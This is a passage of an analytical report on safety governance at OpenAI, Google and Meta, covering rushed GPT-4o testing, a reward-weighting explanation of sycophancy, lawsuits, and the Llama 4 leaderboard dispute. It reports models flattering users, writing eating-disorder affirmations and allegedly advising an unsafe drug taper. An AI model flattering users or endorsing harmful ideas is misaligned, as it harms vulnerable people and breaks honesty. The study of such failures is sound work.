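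The committee has weaknesses similar to those of NASA's outside safety panel. Its members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. It must rely largely on the company for information about the company's models. Apart from Kolter, everyone on the Foundation's board also sits on the company's board, and ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) describes Taylor as chairman of both. The agreements require a second director who serves only the Foundation by late October 2026. As of September, OpenAI had not named one. It had appointed two new directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

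The Foundation has a further conflict of interest because halting an important release could reduce the value of its stake, which had grown to nearly $200 billion by September 2026, and so the money it has for charity. The original nonprofit also stood to benefit from OpenAI's success, but only from profits above the cap. OpenAI's main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, does not yet mention the committee's power to stop a release because OpenAI last updated it in April 2025, before the conversion. Not For Private Gain, which has campaigned against the restructuring, criticizes these gaps but credits OpenAI with letting the committee delay models.

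### Gwern's prediction

After Sutskever left in 2024, Gwern argued that losing safety researchers would eventually damage OpenAI's models as well. OpenAI once had far fewer resources than Google's laboratories, he wrote, but its people had the "taste" to bet on larger language models just as that approach began to work. Several of them cared about safety, and their work on training models with human feedback had helped make chatbots useful. Gwern inferred that an AI company that drives such people out harms its own future progress.

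Gwern expected the damage to take years to show. OpenAI could keep enlarging its models with ideas it already had, and its finances would keep looking better, but it would miss the next major advance because the people most likely to recognise it had left. Those who remained would be afraid to speak up after the revelations about equity and Altman's management. He cited Baidu as a warning, because its researchers had published an early paper on how models improve with scale and the company had still fallen behind. He thought OpenAI was either doing fine or already failing without anyone noticing, and he saw few possibilities in between.

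Gwern wondered whether OpenAI had enough ideas left for a GPT-6. In September 2026, more than two years after the departures, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which set a record of 167 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiles the index, which combines many tests into one score. OpenAI had also set records with o1 (142.3 in December 2024) and GPT-5 (150 in August 2025). These results count heavily against the strongest version of Gwern's argument.

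The weaker claim that OpenAI's lead shrinks as talent moves elsewhere has held up better. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5.1 tied with Astra at 53 in early September 2026 on a different index, run by Artificial Analysis. By the end of the month, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

Anthropic's rise does not show that OpenAI's treatment of safety staff caused the change. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI well before the board crisis and the departures of 2024, and the company has since raised large sums. OpenAI might also have pulled further ahead if Leike's team had stayed, or its money and computing power might have made up for the loss. Gwern did not say when the decline would appear, so later results could still prove him right. He also cared about qualities that a combined test score measures poorly, complaining that ChatGPT's prose was bland beside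 Claude's and that OpenAI had not fixed long-standing flaws in how its models handled spelling.

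## OpenAI: the GPT-4o launch and the flattering update

In May 2024, the month Leike and Sutskever left, OpenAI released GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model. The company made two disputed decisions about launching it. Before the May release, OpenAI fitted its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a date its leaders had already set. In April 2025, it released an update to the model that flattered users and endorsed harmful ideas, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained the update in two post-mortems, and the second describes in detail how the company trains and approves a model.

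### The week of testing in May 2024

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, which covers catastrophic risks such as help with making biological weapons. Three people familiar with the matter told *The Washington Post* that some of the safety team felt pressure to rush these tests, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." The newspaper reported that OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and that testers compressed the work into one week despite complaints from employees.

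OpenAI defended the tests but largely accepted this account of the timing. A representative of its preparedness team said a week was enough to complete the tests, though the schedule had been "squeezed". He had anticipated the problem in April and agreed with senior leaders, including Mira Murati, that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming. The team also held rehearsals and had human evaluators waiting in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A spokesperson said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

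The fallback plan answers part of the criticism, because it let OpenAI keep its date without releasing a version that had failed. But somebody still had to interpret the results, and the preparedness team warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews a scorecard of risks and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have limited time to do so. Reviewers in a hurry have to rely more on the summary they are given, as NASA's reviewers did.

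Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and the article does not identify any danger that the tests missed, so the launch may have been a sound decision even though the testing was thin. But even the preparedness representative said the team's view afterwards was "Let's not do it again", and OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. More time might not have prevented GPT-4o's later problems, because the tests were designed to find catastrophic risks rather than the effect of an agreeable chatbot on a vulnerable person.

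### How users' ratings entered training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second post-mortem, describes how the company updates a model. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's responses on several measures, which it calls reward signals. These cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave.

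The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests.

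A simple example shows how separate changes can pass and still cause trouble together. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on signals that favour agreement, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the share of the total weight that goes to the signals favouring agreement, then

total reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × agreement score

| Weight on agreement (w) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
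|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Flattery scores higher once w passes one-third. Two changes that each add 0.2 would look safe on their own, but together they would train the model to flatter. These numbers are invented, and the post-mortem does not give OpenAI's real weights. Employees' accounts support the general explanation, though. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that staff who examined the update found they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

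### The testers' objection

Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety. They eventually released one known internally as HH. It generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use prepared questions to measure skills such as maths and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. It also did well in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version so that the company can compare it with others. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the test preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

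None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch specifically measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although staff also checked the model's answers to questions about suicide and health. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

The warning came from experienced staff who talk to models before each launch, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them said HH's behaviour "felt" slightly off. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, gave *The New York Times* a similar account, saying HH was too eager to keep a conversation going and praised users in over-the-top language.

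Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion happened outside the formal review. The difference matters because managers can more easily excuse overruling a vague concern than a warning about a specific fault, especially one that OpenAI had already told its models to avoid in the Model Spec.

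OpenAI launched HH because trial users had liked it, despite its testers' doubts, and a week later called this "the wrong call". The company had considered the testers' concerns, whereas complaints from India before the Bing Chat launch apparently never reached the people running it. But OpenAI had no rule that its testers' judgement could stop a release.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, OpenAI measured the task of winning users' approval but had only a poor measure of the task of being candid with them. It increased the reward for approval without adding a sycophancy test, which would have raised the reward for candour. As a result, its metrics improved even though the model got worse.

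Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own. This is good evidence that OpenAI could have measured the fault before launch with methods that existed at the time. It does not prove that Anthropic, or any other company, would have held back an update that users liked.

### The withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Altman announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained almost immediately. When one mockingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a more serious case, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

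The same fault therefore made the model both worse and less safe. A model that praises every business plan is useless to someone deciding whether to invest, and one that encourages self-starvation can do serious harm. But at OpenAI, personality problems did not formally block a launch, and the safety checks that could block one mostly tested for other problems.

On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The response was quick for a product with 500 million weekly users, but it did not fix the problem. The restored version, known internally as GG, dated from late March, and Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that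 OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

In its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback but did not explain why it had approved the launch. The programmer Simon Willison criticised it as "relatively thin". He was much more impressed by the second, which he compared to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025, *2nd May 2025*). In the second post-mortem, OpenAI was frank about having overruled the testers. It also listed usage patterns among the things an A/B test measures, but did not disclose that people in the trial had returned more often.

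### Usage as a target

OpenAI had not always paid much attention to usage figures. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, said that the company hired a firm in early 2023 to measure its audience, and that some colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week was an important measure of success. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI wanted "healthy engagement" and that it watched return visits because they showed that ChatGPT was useful.

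This is reasonable up to a point, since people tend to abandon a tool that gives them bad answers. But OpenAI's own research gave it a reason to be careful. In autumn 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since loneliness may lead people to use a chatbot more, but the study still shows that frequent use is a poor measure of whether users are better off.

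Some employees had worried about emotional dependence for years. In 2020, they debated whether OpenAI should let Replika, an app for creating AI friends, use its technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, tested the underlying model on questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found some of its answers disturbing. She later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Bing Chat's behaviour in 2023 prompted another discussion inside OpenAI about models that might manipulate people.

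GPT-4o was also very important to OpenAI's business. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that people inside OpenAI credited the model with large increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI had trained updates to the model partly on millions of comparisons in which users chose between slightly different answers.

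These accounts are good evidence that favourable user data decided the April launch, since OpenAI gives the same reason. They are weaker evidence that the return rate was decisive, because trial users also said they preferred HH's answers. They do not show that anyone at OpenAI set out to make people dependent on ChatGPT, although some lawsuits allege this.

### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, about two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update, so that update played no part in his death. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denies responsibility. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company's argument that any harm it could be said to have caused was due at least partly to Raine's misuse or unintended use of ChatGPT. OpenAI has separately acknowledged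 that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

Other families and users also sued, and in early 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered their cases coordinated. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12 cases, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the first eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of knowingly releasing a sycophantic, manipulative and addictive chatbot, according to Crowell & Moring's *California Cases to Watch in 2026*.

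In October 2026, eight US states filed their own suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states present sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement and build dependency. The states also allege that the company rushed from one model to the next with too little safety testing. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI responded that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards, but that no system could be perfect.

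These remain allegations. In December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families who did not yet know whether they could hold OpenAI legally responsible. The suits may produce better evidence than press interviews, because plaintiffs can obtain internal messages through the courts about how the company weighed usage against safety.

### OpenAI's promises and later decisions

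In the second post-mortem, OpenAI promised to change how it approves updates:

- It would treat problems with hallucination (a model making things up), deception, reliability and personality as grounds to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process.
- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models followed the Model Spec.
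- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch and give direct feedback.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

The first promise matters most because it would give testers the kind of agreed authority that Kroll and colleagues think a warning needs. It is also hard to check, since a company can hold back an update without outsiders hearing of it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, writing about seven months later, report no launch that OpenAI blocked because of a model's personality.

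There is better evidence that the models improved. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less flattering and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. However, it missed harmful patterns over long conversations, the setting in which Bing Chat had behaved worst. OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations. The MIT team also found GPT-5 much better in simulated mental health crises, though it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

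OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, but users protested and the company quickly restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI's May promises covered new launches but not when to withdraw old models. GPT-4o stayed available until February 13, 2026. OpenAI's official reason for retiring it was falling use, but according to a *Journal* report relayed by The Decoder, officials had said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

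One lawsuit concerns those last weeks. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, asked ChatGPT in January 2026 about reducing her medication. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a schedule for stopping it in about 25 days and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died around February 12, the day before OpenAI removed the model. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that its newer models are better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. No court has ruled on the claims. If they are true, OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o because users liked it had serious consequences.

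Usage also remained a target. In October 2025 Turley told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman said that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again. Neither statement shows that OpenAI relaxed its tests, and customers could now choose ChatGPT's personality. But staff were again under pressure to raise daily use, and HH had done well on that measure.

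## Google: safety staff inside a large company

Google can survive a bad year in AI more easily than OpenAI can. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Micah Hill-Smith, chief executive of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, as saying that leading on models is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks Google could do very well without the best model, because it also has its own chips, cloud service and applications. Google can therefore delay a launch more easily. But its AI researchers answer to executives with other businesses to protect, and a tester's warning may have to pass through several layers of management before it reaches someone who can act on it.

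### Bard and the merger of two laboratories

Before ChatGPT, some of Google's researchers thought the company was too cautious. Noam Shazeer, who helped build its early chatbot LaMDA, probably wrote a leaked memo describing Google as too bureaucratic, slow and risk-averse to beat smaller rivals, according to Fortune (2026). He left to co-found a chatbot company. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Google declared an internal "code red" because it feared for its search business.

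Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Its first advertisement showed Bard making a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and the market value of Google's parent, Alphabet, fell by about $100 billion in a day. Google opened Bard to the public on March 21, less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

Staff who tested Bard had warned that it was not ready. According to Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), one called it a "pathological liar", and another said its scuba diving advice would probably lead to serious injury or death. Bloomberg also reported that members of the Responsible Innovation team, which checked products against Google's AI principles, had concluded that Bard could cause harm and should not launch yet. Two people said that the team's leader, Jen Gennai, overruled the reviewers. Gennai said that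 she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior executives, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

If Gennai is right, Google's executives received the warnings and launched Bard anyway. Google did call Bard an experiment and admit people from a waiting list, and every chatbot of the time made things up. But the competition had changed while the technology had stayed much the same since Google's researchers complained of too much caution, which suggests that competition was a large part of the reason for the launch.

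In April 2023, Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain in California and London-based DeepMind, which it had bought in 2014. A year later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff in *Building for our AI future* that the merger had simplified the company's structure and helped speed up work on its Gemini models. He then moved the remaining model-building teams into Google DeepMind to concentrate the work that used the most computing power and give product teams one place to go for models. On Conway's reasoning, the merger should help because engineers no longer had to coordinate between two laboratories.

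The team behind the Gemini chatbot still worked in the search and advertising division. Google later moved it into DeepMind too. Peers's *Google Fixes AI Structural Flaw* describes the earlier separation as a flaw that had held the company back against OpenAI. The mergers also frustrated staff, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek report based on interviews with about two dozen employees and relayed in PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*.

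### Gemini's rise and fall

Gemini's standing improved slowly. In November 2025, more than two years after the merger, Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals, and OpenAI declared a code red of its own. Google's lead was brief. The company presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised to release it the following month, but had missed three deadlines by August. *Google's DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, says that Google held the model back because internal tests showed it still trailed competitors in areas such as coding. Google eventually shelved it, as United Daily News reported in *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (2026), and announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30.

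Delaying a model that tests badly is a sound decision, and Google could afford it. But this model's fault was that customers would prefer a rival's product, so the delay is weak evidence of what Google would do with a model that sold well but failed a safety test.

The weakness in coding may have come from the parent company's priorities. A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that in the summer of 2025 Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while rivals were working on coding and on agents that carry out tasks. Google accepts that it needs to improve in both areas. Some prominent researchers left in June 2026, but that was too late to have caused the weakness in coding. The engineer, who had been working 60-hour weeks, also said that constant crunch time burns people out.

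Google may have fallen behind by the summer of 2026 simply because it focused on the wrong skill, a mistake a small company might also have made. Its size and layers of management cannot fully explain the change, because the company was much the same when it led in November 2025.

Google responded with another reorganisation. On August 5, 2026, Pichai and Demis Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, would become its chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, without the title of chief executive. Engineers told Nolan that DeepMind was losing its independence, though Google said the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left the same day to start a public benefit corporation. Axios' *Google DeepMind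 CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Dean told *The New York Times* he might make decisions outside a public company that did not serve purely financial interests.

### The late model card

Google researchers helped invent the model card, a document that describes for outsiders how a developer tested a model, what the model can do and where it fails. Yet Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without one. Google published a six-page card about three weeks later, and critics complained that it contained little about tests for dangerous capabilities.

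That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking a public commitment. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers had promised to be open about how they assess risks and explain what part governments and other outside bodies play. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model. It had earlier said that the March version was experimental and that it would publish a model card once the model was generally available.

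The Seoul commitments set no deadline for publication, so Google could argue that it had technically complied. But the public was already using the model, and a model card is most useful to people deciding whether to rely on the model. Microsoft's trial on Bing users in India was similarly ambiguous, because the company may not have considered it a release. A company that decides for itself what counts as a launch can postpone its obligations without openly breaking them. The delay is weaker evidence about the tests, which Google could have finished before it wrote them up.

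### The responsibility team leaves DeepMind

In his 2024 note, Pichai moved some Responsible AI teams from Google Research into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of about 90 people would leave DeepMind in early September for the global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team assesses risks from Gemini, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026, in Russian).

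Staff feared that the team would lose access to the people and models it was meant to assess. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also describes concern about the team's independence and its ability to detect threats. Access matters because a tester who works beside the engineers hears about a training change before anyone writes it up. A tester in another division is more likely to depend on summaries.

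The team may not be fully independent, because global affairs has its own interest in the results. For example, the team might find that a new Gemini model gives useful help with a biological weapon while its colleagues in global affairs are telling legislators that Google's existing safeguards are enough.

One argument for the move is that Kavukcuoglu has to deliver Gemini, so a safety team that reports to him depends on the person whose launch it might delay. The presidential commission on *Challenger* wanted NASA's safety staff to be independent of the programmes they oversaw, though it also wanted them to have direct authority. Helen King, who leads Google's team, gave assurances about its access, computing power, headcount and freedom to publish, according to Darth Sahara. Those are the right things to protect, but they don't include the power to stop a launch. King has also co-chaired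 the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews DeepMind's research and projects, as Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* explains. If she keeps that seat, the team will still have a way to influence launch decisions.

Google has tried a similar arrangement before. The Responsible Innovation team that assessed Bard was part of the compliance office, in the global affairs division. Wired reported in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* that the team lost its leader in January 2024 and Google began restructuring it. A spokesperson said its work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details. The team's location may have had nothing to do with the decision on Bard, since executives anxious about ChatGPT could have overruled reviewers in any division. Still, the precedent gives DeepMind's staff a reason to be wary. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon only weeks after the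 2026 move, so the model will be an early test of the new arrangement.

### The Pentagon agreement

In April 2026, Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The dispute that followed was mainly about the ethics of surveillance and autonomous weapons rather than faults in a model. It is still a good test of whether staff can change a decision at Google, because many objected before the company signed, and one kept a detailed account of how they did so.

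Alex Turner was a research scientist on DeepMind's AI safety team. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), he describes trying nearly every channel open to him.

| Date in 2026 | What Turner did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February | Emailed Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud, at Jeff Dean's suggestion | None of them replied |
| Late February | Organised a petition to Dean, with about 250 signatures | Dean later signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its own dispute with the Pentagon |
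| March | Urged Google's lawyers to file a brief as well | Google did not, though Microsoft did |
| March | Circulated a memo predicting that Google would give way | Senior managers still thought it would not |
| March 17 | Proposed over lunch that Dean head a body to review contracts | Dean did not take up the idea |
| April | Sent Hassabis a 25-page framework for military contracts | Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who never told him their assessment |
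| Late April | Signed a letter to Pichai with more than 600 colleagues | Google signed the agreement |

Turner's framework resembled the advance agreements that Kroll and colleagues recommend. A seven-member review body, with two members from Google Cloud, would advise on contracts and could delay each one by up to ten days. Pichai could overrule it, but Google would have to disclose that in a yearly report to its AI staff. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, but he thinks Google should then have walked away from the deal.

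The letter to Pichai asked him to refuse all classified work. About 20 directors and vice presidents signed it openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, told Bloomberg that the company responded to such concerns by encouraging staff to trust its leaders. In March, nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI had signed a joint letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*.

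Hundreds of people spoke up, so fear does not explain this outcome. They lacked any agreed power to affect the decision. Turner, one participant, can only infer what Dean and Hassabis said in private. He reasons that if Dean had threatened to resign, the contract would contain some binding limits. The objections did have one effect outside the company. *The New York Times* reported in March that Google staff's signatures on the brief for Anthropic had made some officials wary of relying on Google.

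Google's staff had more success in 2018, when about 4,000 signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and the company abandoned it. Google then published AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance that violates international norms, but it removed those prohibitions in February 2025. Turner says Google now tests whether benefits substantially outweigh harms, which is hard to judge for a contract when Google won't know what the customer is doing. Pichai had also told staff in his 2024 note that Google "is a business" and not a place to "debate politics".

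Outside pressure probably mattered at least as much. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia accepted similar terms, according to Fortune (2026). After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Google could also have refused, but it had just seen what might happen if it did.

Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and AI principles. Under the Pentagon agreement, Google's systems should not carry out domestic mass surveillance or choose targets without appropriate human control, according to Главком's Ukrainian report *Працівники Google заявили про заборону говорити про ризики ШІ*. Turner replies that "should not" does not bind the Pentagon. He gives Google some credit for withdrawing its bid for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. The review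 may therefore work better for contracts that are plainly for weapons than for those with an open-ended purpose.

The agreement also affects safety work on the model. In a post quoted by Fortune, Turner wrote that Google had accepted having no veto over uses and had promised to modify its safety filters at the government's request. He also expects the military to run Gemini on computers with no connection to Google. One way to catch a model deceiving its users is to read its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, but Google's engineers could not do that on a classified network. Turner is guessing about the technical arrangement, and the military could train its own staff to do the monitoring. But if he is right, Google will have to rely more on its tests before delivery, because its own staff will learn little from how the model behaves afterwards.

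Several people resigned over Google's military work. Turner left in June. René Mayrhofer, a director for Android platform security, also resigned, with a notice period due to run until August. Collins (2026) took its headline, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, from his complaint. Some London staff began a union drive in May. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, the UK's conciliation service. Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, resigned in the autumn, and their departures exposed another obstacle to speaking out.

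### A lifelong ban on criticism

On October 21, 2026, Liguori told the BBC that "in principle" she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day, Kirsch published the non-disparagement clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for legally protected disclosures, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Other UK staff then checked their contracts, and some found the same clause.

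Dozens of employees discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform. One told *The Washington Post* that the public often learns about AI harms only through the people who work on it (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). OpenAI's old exit agreements put departing employees' vested shares at risk. The reports on Google describe no such penalty, but a former employee could still fear a lawsuit or damage to their career.

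On October 30, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On November 3, a spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its terms for new hires so that the ban on criticism ends when they leave. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* quotes the spokesperson as adding that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility".

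The clause stays in existing contracts, and neither change lifts the ban for current Google employees. The promise not to enforce the clause, made in an internal discussion, is reassuring but gives former staff less certainty than an amended contract would. Employees asked Google to remove the clause from current agreements, and Google did not say in its statement whether it would.

UK law already limits the clause's effect. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes a contract term void to the extent that it bars a worker from making a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a listed failure, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health and safety. The Act sets stricter conditions for going to the press than for telling an employer.

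An engineer with evidence that Google had hidden a dangerous fault in Gemini would therefore have a good chance of protection, but one who objected to a lawful military contract, or thought a week was too short to test a model, might have none. Few employees can be sure in advance whether they would be protected, so the clause can discourage them even where a court would refuse to enforce it. One employee told the *Post*, "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

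Google says staff can take concerns to senior leaders through internal channels. Kirsch says he raised the clause in a formal disclosure in September and that nothing changed. The promise not to enforce it came nine days after he and Liguori went public.

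## Meta: Llama 4 and the reorganisation after it

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can survive a weak AI model because, like Google, it makes its money elsewhere. In April 2025 it released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download and run. The case mainly concerns model quality, because Meta advertised a score earned by a version that the public did not get. Meta then rebuilt its AI division at great expense.

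### The version on the leaderboard

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training. In a launch post quoted by Willison, Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI group, claimed that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks. He added that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. According to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, that score put it second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro.

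Meta had tuned the experimental version of Maverick for conversation. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons users had voted on, and The Decoder (2025) reports that the tuned model consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena also tested the downloadable version. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and quotes a user who found it in 32nd place.

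Meta had some defence. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models, and that the entry had "Experimental" in its name. Meta told reporters that it tried out many versions of its models. But a reader of the launch post would naturally take the score of 1417 as a measure of Maverick. LMArena changed its rules and said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised.

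Critics also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on test-set questions, which would have invalidated the results on those tests. Meta denied this, and Neowin reports that an executive also rejected the wider charge of manipulating benchmarks. The leaderboard dispute doesn't contradict Meta's denial that it trained on test questions, because a company can tune a model to please voters without doing so.

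### How votes become a score

A visitor to LMArena types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Simply counting wins would flatter a model that had faced weak opponents. LMArena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes at once. On its scale,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

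Two models with equal scores should each win half the votes, and a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64%. The method assumes that each published score comes from an unbiased sample of votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that private testing breaks this assumption, because LMArena let companies test several unreleased variants and publish a score only for the one they chose.

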